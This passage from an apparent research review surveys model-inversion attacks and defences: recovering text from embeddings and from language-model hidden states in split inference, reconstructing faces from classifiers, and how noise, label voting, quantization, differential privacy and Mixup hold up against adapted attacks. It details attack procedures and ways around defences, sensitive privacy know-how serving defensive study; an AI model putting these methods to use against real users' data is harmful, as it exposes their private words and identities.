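Matching the embedding more closely did not always recover the text more accurately. On GTR-base, the correction step raised the token F1 from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowered the cosine similarity from 0.94 to 0.87. The search had found wordings that matched the embedding better than the corrected text did but shared fewer words with the original. Attacks on face models have the same problem when they raise a classifier's confidence without improving the likeness.

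Zhang and colleagues describe ZSinvert as needing many fewer queries than Vec2Text, but the comparison depends on how many texts the attacker wants. With 30 candidates and 30 possible next tokens for each, a 32-token ZSinvert search takes about 28,000 queries, and the nine passes they used take about 250,000 per text. Vec2Text needs five million queries for training but only a few thousand per text after that. By this count, ZSinvert uses fewer queries than Vec2Text for up to about 20 texts, but more for a whole stolen database.

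Zhang and colleagues tested reconstructions of real emails from the energy company Enron by asking GPT-4 whether each one leaked "any information" about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82% to 92% of them, depending on the embedding model. This test is easy to pass, and they don't report how often unrelated emails pass it. But one reconstruction did reveal that the recipient had been promoted to MD.

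### Noise added to embeddings

A company can add random noise to each embedding before storing it. Both studies tested this on GTR-base. In the table, the noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. The second column is calculated for an embedding of length 1 with 768 entries. Noise with standard deviation σ then has a length of about σ√768 and lowers the cosine similarity to the original embedding to about 1/√(1 + 768σ²). Search quality is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the top ten results are ranked.

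| Noise level | Cosine with the clean embedding | Search quality | Vec2Text, BLEU | ZSinvert, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

In 2023, adding noise of 0.01 to embeddings ruined Vec2Text's reconstructions and lowered search quality by only 2%. Morris and colleagues cautioned that an attacker might do better by training on noisy embeddings. ZSinvert works despite this noise without such training. Its texts reach a cosine of only about 0.9 on clean embeddings, so an error of 0.04 in the target makes little difference. Noise of 0.1 did weaken ZSinvert, but it also made the search useless.

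### Hidden states matched one token at a time

Split inference gives an attacker more to match, because every token has its own vector. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attacked GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, using white-box access and the hidden states from its last layer. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so each state depends only on the current token and those before it. The attacker can therefore recover the prompt's tokens in order.

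For each position, the attacker:

1. starts from an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's own vector, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token
2. runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus this vector
3. follows the gradient to reduce the squared difference between the resulting hidden state and the leaked one, and repeats until the difference is below 0.0001 or the steps run out
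4. lists the real tokens whose vectors are nearest, tries each in the model and accepts the first that reproduces the leaked state, or the nearest token if none does.

The search can move between real tokens until step 4, when the attacker commits to one. Słowikowski and Majewski tested three settings on ten-token prompts from web pages.

| Setting | Maximum steps | Tokens tried | Prompts | Exact match |
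|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

They credit the last improvement to the longer list of tokens, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test with a 2,000-token list, 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for about half of the improvement. The longest list covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so step 4 is itself a substantial search.

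The attacker can also tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original. After choosing each token, they measure the distance between the model's state and the leaked one. For prompts recovered exactly, these distances added up to about 10⁻¹¹, which is rounding error. A wrong token caused a jump, and the total kept rising because every later state depends on that token. By the end of the prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect reconstructions differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

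Errors were most common on words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose vectors lie close to many others. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover. They may be right, but much of their evidence is a count of failures. Common words appear more often, so they would have the most failures even if every token were equally hard to recover.

### Whether two prompts can share a hidden state

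A perfect match proves that a reconstruction is right only if no other prompt gives the same states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such collisions almost never occur. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and most chat models, whose components are smooth functions. If a developer starts from random parameters and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, with probability 1 no two prompts within the model's length limit have the same final hidden state.

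Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its hidden state is ab for one prompt and a + b for another. The states are equal only on the curve (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1. A curve has no area, so randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of lying on it. A real model has billions of parameters, but for any two prompts, the parameter settings that make their states equal also have zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that randomly chosen starting parameters still have zero probability of landing in such a set after training. Since there are finitely many prompts, the sets for all pairs combined also have zero volume.

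In each of six models, they also compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. A developer could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

The theorem guarantees that the answer is unique but doesn't provide a way to find it. The paper's algorithm for finding it, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the leaked state, then moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt on GPT-2, that takes at most about a million trials. An attacker with only the final state would face about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

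SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, then checks real tokens at each step until one fits. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran it on 100 of their own prompts, it recovered them all at 0.65 seconds per token, while their high-accuracy setting recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token.

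*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs. A vector that belongs to no real token can produce nearly the right hidden state, which may be why some gradient searches matched the leaked state closely but still ended at the wrong token. The paper calls a model invertible only if someone can find a working inverse in practice. By that standard, Słowikowski and Majewski's claim that their method applies directly to embedding APIs is too strong, because such an API normally returns one vector per text and does not expose the model's weights.

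Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling users' exact words and should have the same legal duties as someone who handles the text itself. The argument is strong for a split-inference server that holds the weights and receives every state. It is weaker for someone with a single vector, because no one has shown that long texts can be recovered exactly from one.

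### Noise, rounding and unknown weights

Two hidden states can be different and still too close to tell apart after noise or rounding. If the closest pair is a distance m apart, an error shorter than m/2 can't make one prompt's state look like another's. Von Strauss (2025) proves in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that m/2 is the exact limit. For Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

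von Strauss found no collisions among sampled prompts at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. They found no collisions, and SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two models. The results are compatible, because rounding a state can merge it with its neighbours, whereas rounding the weights makes a slightly different model that computes its own separate states. Neither result follows from the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers.

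Rounding can also stop an attack by blocking its search, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the information is gone. Liu and Zhu found that a standard white-box attack got no usable gradient from palmprint classifiers stored at 8 bits, because tiny changes don't alter a rounded value. RLB-MI, which needs scores but no gradients, still succeeded for 26% of people on a palmprint classifier stored at 4 bits, about half its rate at full precision.

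An attacker may not know the exact weights, for instance if a client has fine-tuned its part of the model. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tested this on GPT-2, split after its sixth layer, with 32-token Wikipedia passages. Some attackers had the client's fine-tuned layers, and others had only the public version. Some also saw the gradients the server returns to the client when the two train the model together.

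| What the attacker sees | Weights | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Public | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Hidden states | Fine-tuned | 94.8% | 20.2% |
| Hidden states and gradients | Public | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| Hidden states and gradients | Fine-tuned | 98.3% | 58.6% |

Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret hardly reduced the number of tokens recovered. But the client had trained on only 128 passages, so its weights were probably still close to the public ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about models whose weights were never public. The gradients helped because each one contains information about the next token.

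### Protecting split inference

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested split inference on current models, with the first five blocks of layers running on the device and a server that has access to all the weights. Their attack, ActInv, optimises the vectors for every token at once, then replaces each with the nearest real token. It recovered about 99% of the tokens both in questions sent to Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters and in messages between doctors and patients, which averaged 112 tokens. On shortened prompts, it was as accurate as SIPIT and took 0.78 minutes per prompt, compared with 4.92 for SIPIT.

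The device can add noise to the hidden states before sending them. On Qwen3-0.6B, 94.5% of the tokens that ActInv returned were still correct at a noise variance of 0.1. At a variance of 1, only 3.6% were correct, but the server's answers were also useless. In one example, the server answered a question about why people enjoy horror films with text about investment returns. The same noise gave much less protection on Falcon3-1B, where 78.7% of the returned tokens were correct.

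The device can also set some entries of each hidden state to zero. Removing the smallest entries gives limited protection, so Fan and Wang designed PriPert, which chooses the entries whose removal should cause the largest reconstruction error. The table gives the share of returned tokens that were correct on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Entries set to zero | Smallest entries | Entries chosen by PriPert |
|---|---|---|
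| 10% | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 37.3% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 18.0% |
| 90% | 27.8% | 3.5% |

Fan and Wang report only a small loss in answer quality, as graded by GPT-4o. They also argue that ActInv already counts as an adaptive attack because it compares states by cosine, which they say ignores zeros. That is only partly true, because if the real state is (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0), the true input scores 0.6 while an input that produces (3, 0) scores 1, so the wrong input ranks higher. An attacker who compared only the entries that were not zeroed would get a perfect match from the true input. Even with half its entries missing, each Qwen3-0.6B state has about 500 exact numbers left, so PriPert may offer much less protection against that attacker.

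Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each hidden state with a secret one from an earlier batch. It cut exact recovery of passages to at most 1.5%, but attackers still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and 48% to 66% of names. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 27% to 32%. In another test, they compressed each state from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attack that took the compression into account still recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens on average, depending on where they split the model.

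Other protections avoid exposing readable states at all. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system that runs the sensitive operations inside secure hardware and another that uses cryptography to compute on data the server can't read. Fan and Wang consider cryptographic methods too slow for phones and other small devices, which most need a server's help.

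## Defences that alter the scores an API returns

Customers use scores to decide how much to trust an answer. A clinic might accept a classifier's answer when the score is above 0.95 and send every other scan to a radiologist. A picture library can rank its search results by score. Customers can also check calibration, meaning whether the classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives scores near 0.8. These uses all need more than a bare label, so many defences keep the scores but try to remove some of what they reveal about the input.

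The simplest defences take little away from customers but don't stop every attack. Rounding scores creates a few ties in a ranking, and in the 2015 test it stopped only the published version of the face attack. Returning scores for only the top classes still lets customers apply thresholds, but an attacker could use other settings in language model APIs to reconstruct the hidden values. Returning only labels leaves customers with no scores to use, and BREP-MI and LOKT can still recover faces.

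### Random noise and crafted noise

An API can add random noise to each score. If it draws new noise for every query, an attacker can send the same picture many times and average the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 100 answers reduces it to 0.005, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 0.001. The provider can prevent this by computing the noise from the picture, so that a repeated query gets the same answer. But the attacker can then average the answers for slightly altered copies of the picture, which get different noise but have almost the same true score.

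An attacker who has only one stored response can't average out the noise, so noise protects scores posted online better than it protects the people a classifier can identify. In both cases, customers get less accurate scores. If a clinic's cut-off is 0.8, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 pushes a true score of 0.85 below the cut-off about 16% of the time. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) reports that the noise-based defences of the time weakened inversion but significantly harmed the models' performance.

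*Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples* (Wen, Yiu and Hui, 2021) proposes choosing the noise deliberately. The provider trains its own inverse model, like the one Yang and colleagues used. For each query, the provider uses that model's gradient to find the change in the logits that most worsens the reconstruction. If the change would alter the label, the provider raises the original class's logit until it is the highest again.

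On a FaceScrub classifier, Wen and colleagues' defence, which adds noise to the returned scores, raised the attacker's mean squared error from 0.0126 to 0.2453 without reducing the classifier's accuracy. When the attacker knew of the defence and trained the inverse model to withstand such noise, the error fell to 0.0271. This removed about 94% of the added error, though Wen and colleagues describe the defence as performing "a little" worse. When the provider trained its own inverse model in the same way, the error rose to 0.1657, but they don't report whether the attacker then trained again.

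An attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a query, because this defence computes the noise from the input and so adds the same noise each time. The defence leaves accuracy unchanged, but it makes the scores less useful to customers. It moved the logits by 2.2 on average, and a shift of that size in one logit changes the ratio between its score and another's about ninefold. That would disrupt most thresholds and calibration checks.

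A defence that alters the scores but leaves every label unchanged has no effect on label-only attacks. To hinder those, an API has to sometimes return a different label or refuse to answer.

### Stealthy Shield Defense

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, proposed a defence, SSD, that sometimes changes the label. It works on a finished model. For each query, the API:

1. computes the usual scores, f
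2. draws a class y at random, with each class i's chance proportional to exp(fᵢ/T)
3. looks up q, the average score vector for validation photographs of class y
4. returns the vector p that is closest to q by KL divergence, among those that differ from f by no more than εH in total.

T is a temperature, which Zhuang and colleagues set to 0.1. H is the entropy of the scores, −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the scores spread out. The distortion limit εH therefore lets SSD change uncertain answers a lot and confident ones very little.

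In the toy model, the input (2, 1) has scores of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and an entropy of 0.832. With ε = 0.35, the total change can be at most 0.291. Suppose that the average scores are (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) for class 1 and (0.06, 0.90, 0.04) for class 2. SSD draws class 1 about 98% of the time and returns (0.811, 0.113, 0.076). If it draws class 2, it returns (0.520, 0.390, 0.090). A customer who refers every case with a top score below 0.8 to a person would refer this one without SSD, but usually not with it.

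Pulling scores towards a class average makes different photographs of one person harder to tell apart. Zhuang and colleagues express this aim as minimising conditional mutual information, which measures how much the predicted class Ŷ reveals about the input X once the true class Y is known. They prove that

I(X; Ŷ | Y) = I(X; Ŷ) − I(Ŷ; Y)

and conclude that minimising it makes predictions depend less on the input and more on the true class. That conclusion is too strong, because the identity fixes only the difference between the two terms. A classifier that gives every photograph the same answer brings both terms to zero and is useless. The distortion limit is what preserves usefulness. The measure also concerns a single predicted class, whereas an attacker may see the whole list of scores.

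The table shows attack accuracy on two networks of the same design, one trained on photos of 1,000 people from CelebA and the other on photos of 530 people from FaceScrub. C2FMI is another genetic-algorithm attack.

| Attack | Access | CelebA | CelebA with SSD | FaceScrub | FaceScrub with SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Scores | 18.0% | 3.2% | 55.2% | 32.2% |
| C2FMI | Scores | 5.8% | 1.2% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
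| RLB-MI | Scores | 44% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 26.8% | 1.8% | 50.6% | 9.2% |
| LOKT | Labels | 50.2% | 1.2% | 90.2% | 15.8% |
| Classifier's own accuracy | | 92.1% | 87.1% | 98.2% | 97.0% |

SSD weakened the label attacks most. By contrast, Purifier, an earlier defence that uses a trained network to rewrite the scores, cut MIRROR to 3.6% on the CelebA model but left the label attacks BREP-MI and LOKT at 22.8% and 40.2%.

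The random draw probably explains the difference. Suppose the CelebA classifier gives one person a score of 0.30 and divides the other 0.70 equally among nine people. By the published formula, SSD draws the top person only 2% of the time. About 96% of the time it draws one of the 990 people who scored zero, and the entropy is high enough for SSD to move that person into first place, so the API usually returns the name of someone unrelated. That misleads an attacker who is testing generated faces, but it would also mislead a customer with a blurred photograph, and customers use scores to catch such cases. Zhuang and colleagues measured accuracy and the average change in the scores, but not calibration.

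None of these attackers knew about SSD, but Zhuang and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that repeats a query and counts the answers. In the example above, the top person would come up about 20 times as often as any one unrelated person, so several hundred repeats should usually be enough to identify the top person. Repeating every query that many times would raise BREP-MI's roughly 60,000 queries per person to tens of millions.

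They propose computing the random draw from the picture, using a method that gives similar pictures the same draw. Repeating a query would then reveal nothing new, but a customer who got a wrong name would keep getting it. They did not test the attack or the remedy.

### One label for a neighbourhood of inputs

*Robust Privacy* takes a different approach, in which the API returns only labels and chooses each one by vote. It makes N copies of the input, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. A small change to the input hardly affects the vote, so the label stays constant over a neighbourhood of radius

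R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.1, p_A is 95% and p_B is 5%, then R is about 0.16.

Under the certificate, every input within R of the real one gets the same label, with confidence 1 − α. If α is 0.01, someone who sees that label and must guess which of two such inputs produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time. An input near the boundary between two classes may have no certified radius.

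The certificate is most useful when the secret is a single number. In one test, the attacker knew everything about a patient except their age and saw that a model had labelled the patient high-risk. By trying different ages, the attacker could find the youngest that still got this label. Without the defence, the range of possible ages below 60 had a median width of 23.5 years. It widened to 27.7 years at σ = 0.6 and 30.0 years at σ = 1, while the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 92.9% and 84.2% respectively.

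For faces, the certified neighbourhood is tiny. With 100 copies, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, R can't exceed about 0.17 even if all the copies get the same label. Spread over a colour picture 64 pixels on a side, that is a change of about 0.0015 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels, and two photographs of the same person differ by far more. The certificate therefore can't explain the protection against inversion, which rests on experiments with BREP-MI:

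| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Vote, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Vote, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Vote, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Random label 5% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |
| Differential privacy, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differential privacy, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

Voting gave the best results, though the accuracies in every row may be too high. The undefended classifier identified all 1,000 test photographs correctly, so the photographs were either unusually easy or part of its training data.

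An attacker could quickly undo the random labels by repeating a query, because the true label would be the most common answer. With the vote, repeating a query only gives a better estimate of the outcome, much as using more copies would. Raising N from 10 to 100 copies at σ = 0.08 lowered the attack's accuracy from 12% to 8% and raised the classifier's by about 3 points. But using 100 copies requires 100 runs of the model per query, and customers get no scores. The API could publish each label's share of the vote instead, but an attacker could then follow small changes in the shares as they would in scores.

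BREP-MI ran with its usual settings and was not adapted to the defence. An attacker could adapt by taking wider steps that cross the neighbourhood, or by training a copy of the model on its labels and inverting the copy, as LOKT does. *Robust Privacy* does not test LOKT, but it finds that voting doesn't prevent copying. A student model trained on the labels lost accuracy only as the original model's accuracy fell.

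The certificate also doesn't limit what many labels reveal together. In the first section, the attacker located the toy model's input by shifting it and noting where the label changed. Voting doesn't move a straight boundary between two classes, so the same search would still work.

### Lower precision inside the model

A provider can also change the scores by storing the model's weights and internal values with fewer bits. The same input always gets the same answer, so an attacker has no noise to average out. In October 2026, Liu and Zhu tested this on a classifier of 50 people's palmprints. Simple rounding to 4 bits cut the success rate of the RLB-MI attack from 54% to 32%, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.0% to 60.1%.

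They then adjusted the rounding to regain accuracy. They penalised any adjustment that spread the classes further apart than in the rounded model, because attacks exploit the differences between classes. The resulting defence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, to 96.6%, and reduced the number of people RLB-MI recovered from 27 to 13 (26%).

The method worked better on palmprints than on irises or faces. On irises, the 4-bit version lowered RLB-MI's success only from 90.7% to 86.7%. On faces, a version averaging 3.5 bits raised RLB-MI's success from 57.9% to 60.4%, although the label attacks got weaker. The accuracies are also slightly too high, because Liu and Zhu used the test photographs to choose which version of each model to keep.

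They also added SSD to a lower-precision iris classifier, averaging 4.5 bits. This cut BREP-MI's success rate from 63.3% to 37.3% and the classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. On the full-precision iris classifier, SSD barely changed BREP-MI's success rate, which fell from 66.0% to 65.3%.

The distortion limit explains much of this contrast. The full-precision classifier was so confident that SSD could hardly alter its scores, whereas Liu and Zhu had tuned the 4.5-bit version to give less extreme scores. With ε at 0.1 for both, they estimated that SSD would change 0.26% of the full-precision classifier's labels and 5% of the 4.5-bit version's. The label changes that hinder the attack also deprive customers of the classifier's original labels.

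SSD was less dependable against attacks that use scores. On one 4-bit iris classifier, adding it raised RLB-MI's success rate from 81.3% to 88.0%. None of these attacks was adapted to SSD, so even the good results may not hold against an attacker who knows about it.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy acts during training, before anyone queries the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each training record can move the model's parameters at each step and adds random noise to the combined change. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For any set S of possible models, the guarantee is

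Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε is unrelated to the ε in SSD, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, including a record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely, apart from δ. The guarantee also covers anything an attacker later computes from the model, so no number of queries can average out the noise. NIST concludes that differential privacy protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of training records.

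Differentially private training doesn't protect the inputs that customers send to the finished model, so a posted score vector can reveal as much about its input as before. It also normally protects one record at a time, whereas a face classifier is trained on many photographs of each person. If 30 photographs of someone are in the training set and ε is 1 for each, ε for all of them together can be 30. Including those photographs could then change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to exp(30), or about 10 trillion.

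The provider could instead treat all of a person's photographs as one record. But with a small ε, the model would have to behave almost the same whether or not it had trained on that person, so it couldn't reliably recognise them. This may be why *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* calls differential privacy ineffective against inversion while NIST recommends it. NIST discusses individual records, while the 2020 paper discusses what an attacker can learn about the training data as a whole.

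Budgets are often large in practice. NIST cites the 2020 US census, which used an ε of 19.61, and exp(19.61) is about 330 million. The DP-SGD models in *Robust Privacy* had budgets between 3.25 million and 115 million, too large for the formal guarantee to mean anything. Their measured resistance to BREP-MI applies only to that attack. NIST also recommends auditing models, for example by planting distinctive records in the training data and checking whether they appear in the outputs.

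### Official guidance on limiting outputs

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, March 2025 edition), has a section on mitigating privacy attacks that doesn't mention rounding scores, adding noise to them or withholding them. The section does list limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones, but as defences against model extraction, and it warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can bypass them.

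Query limits also hinder some inversion attacks more than others. A cap of 10,000 queries per account would not stop SMILE, but it would stop RLB-MI unless the attacker opened several accounts.

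## Defences built into training, and attacks adapted to them

A provider can also change how it trains a classifier so that the finished model reveals less about its training data. Researchers usually test such a defence by running a standard attack and reporting how far the attack's accuracy falls. A large drop may mean that the model no longer reveals the faces it was trained on, or only that this particular attack failed to recover them.

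In October 2026, Smith and colleagues adapted a standard attack and recovered many faces that defences had seemed to protect. In November, *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explained why some defences make the attack's search fail and recommended another defence, Mixup. The October attack had already beaten a milder form of Mixup. In both papers, the attacker has access to the model's gradients, so the results apply only partly to attacks through an API.

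The November paper examines three defences:

- BiDO, which Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, penalises hidden layers for depending on the input photograph and rewards them for depending on the person's identity.
- MIDRE, from Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, blanks out a square of each training photograph, in a new place each time the network sees it.
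- Negative label smoothing, from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, sets the training target above 1 for the right person and below 0 for everyone else.

The designers of BiDO and MIDRE argue that models trained with these defences retain less private information. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found evidence against this. BiDO is supposed to lower a statistical measure of how strongly the hidden layers depend on the input, but in the first of four blocks of layers the measure was 73.7 with BiDO and 71.7 without it. When the researchers changed BiDO's settings so that the measure fell to 2.2, the attack became slightly more accurate.

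For the MIDRE defence, Tran and colleagues found that erasing 40% of every training photograph cut attack accuracy from 87% to 28%, while removing 40% of the photographs from the training set made no difference. They conclude that the model must not be trained on whole faces. But Torp and colleagues removed more than 97% of the pixels from each training image and could still reconstruct the faces, so hiding pixels can't fully explain why MIDRE works.

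### False certainty about strangers

Zhang and colleagues showed each classifier photographs of people it had not been trained to recognise and recorded its highest score for each photograph. They call high confidence on such pictures "false certainty". The table gives their results for a classifier trained to recognise 530 people from FaceScrub. The attack in the table is PPA, the white-box attack that searches a ready-made face generator.

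| Training | Classifier's accuracy | Average confidence about strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | 90.6% | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2% | 0.90 | 16.0% |

PPA starts with randomly generated faces and changes them to raise the classifier's score for the target person. In an ordinary classifier, that score is high only near the target's real face, so a rising score means a closer likeness. In the three defended classifiers, it is also high for many faces that look nothing like the target. The search soon reaches one of these faces, the gradient shrinks, and the face hardly changes after that.

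With negative label smoothing, the false certainty comes directly from the training target. For a three-class model and a smoothing factor of −0.3, the usual target (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). No probability can reach 1.2, so training never stops pushing the correct class's logit up and the others down.

Zhang and colleagues also trained eight versions of each defence at different settings. The versions that were more confident about strangers resisted the attack better, with correlations of −0.91 or stronger. That alone doesn't prove that confidence causes the resistance, because a stronger setting could affect both. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO, also trains on pictures of strangers. This lowered the average confidence from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%, which is evidence against a simple causal link.

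### Softening the outputs

A more direct test changes a model's confidence after training. Dividing every logit by a temperature T above 1 makes the scores less extreme but keeps the classes in the same order. If the toy model's logits were (10, 5, 0), class 1 would score 0.993. With T = 5 they become (2, 1, 0), and the score falls to 0.665, as before.

When Zhang and colleagues raised T from 4 to 35 on defended models, average confidence about strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% (24% in the paper's introduction) to 84%. The models' labels did not change. Sharpening an ordinary model's outputs lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

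Dividing the logits can't add information about anyone's face, so whatever the attacker recovered at T = 35 was already in the model at T = 4. This is strong evidence that the defences had hidden information about the faces from the search without removing it from the model.

The 55-point gain from softening the model's outputs is weaker evidence that a vanishing gradient was to blame. PPA's usual loss first divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which cancels any temperature. If the test used that loss, softening could affect only the stages where PPA picks its starting faces and its final results by their scores. But Struppek and colleagues had tested PPA's stages separately and found that the search mattered most. Attack accuracy fell from 83% to 70% when they used a model trained with negative label smoothing only to pick the starting faces, and to 17% when they used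 it only to guide the search. Better starting faces and final choices therefore seem unlikely to explain the gain.

### The cost to face recognition

A face recognition system is often shown people who are not enrolled, and it normally rejects them because their best match has a low score. An overconfident model may instead match a stranger to an enrolled person with a score near 1. If the system is checking faces against a police watchlist, the police could stop the wrong person.

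Zhang and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it accepted 95% of photographs of enrolled people. At that setting, the ordinary model accepted 19% of strangers, the model trained with BiDO 23%, the one with MIDRE 28%, and the one with negative label smoothing 98%.

The last figure depends heavily on the threshold. With negative label smoothing, a random photograph of an enrolled person still scored higher than a random photograph of a stranger 93.7% of the time, about the same as in the ordinary model. If both figures hold, a stricter threshold should exist that accepts at least 87% of enrolled people's photographs and no more than a fifth of strangers'. Raising the threshold would reduce the many false matches an operator would get at the old one, but it would also turn away more enrolled people.

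### Mixup under the standard attack

Mixup, an ordinary training technique, blends pairs of photographs and their labels. If a training image is 70% one person and 30% another, the target scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The model learns to give intermediate faces intermediate scores, so it is less likely to give a confident score to the face of someone outside the training data.

On the FaceScrub classifier, Mixup cut PPA's accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and lowered the average confidence about strangers to 0.27. The classifier's own accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Across two datasets, two network designs and two attacks, attack accuracy was lowest with Mixup in seven of the eight combinations. Softening the labels without blending the photographs gave no protection.

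These results show that a defence can strongly resist PPA without false certainty. They are weaker evidence of privacy, because the attacks still used their usual loss function. Zhang and colleagues also found that under Mixup the search had small gradients and produced a face far from the target, much like under the defences they criticise.

### A new loss and larger steps

Smith and colleagues kept the same trained models and generator and changed only how PPA searches. They multiplied its initial step size by ten and replaced its loss with one of two others. The first was cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the target person's score. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which shrinks to 0 as p approaches 1 and is −0.001 at a score of 0.999.

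The other loss borrows the formula for negative label smoothing. With a factor of −0.05 and hundreds of classes, the slope is about p − 1.05. At a score of 0.999 that is −0.051, about 50 times as large as with ordinary cross-entropy. Because the slope never gets closer to zero than about −0.05, the attacker can keep improving a face after the model has become almost certain of it. The same property makes the defended model overconfident during training.

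The table compares standard PPA with the best result from the standard and two adapted versions, using the same type of network as above.

| Training | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, best | CelebA, standard | CelebA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
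| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

The ordinary models also leaked more under the adapted attack, so the fair comparison is between models in the same column. On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing seemed to reduce attack accuracy by 72 points, but the reduction was only 28 points against the best attack. On CelebA, the adapted attacks hardly improved on the standard one, and negative label smoothing still roughly halved attack accuracy. Mixup's protection almost disappeared on both datasets.

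The gradient explains only part of this. Cross-entropy with larger steps raised attack accuracy against negative label smoothing on FaceScrub to 46.7%, even though the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes at high confidence, and it worked better than the new loss against Mixup. Struppek and colleagues had tried both changes in 2023, but separately, which made the defence look much stronger than it was. From a baseline of 14.3%, cross-entropy alone reached 23.6% and larger steps alone reached 19.4%.

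The two papers tested Mixup at different strengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A setting called α controls how evenly Mixup blends each pair of photographs. Smith and colleagues used 0.4, which gives both photographs at least a quarter of the weight in 29% of blends. Zhang and colleagues used 2.5, which does so in 75%. The stronger setting may explain why standard PPA reached only 10.9% on FaceScrub in November, compared with 48.8% in October. It might also protect better against the adapted attack, but neither paper tested that combination.

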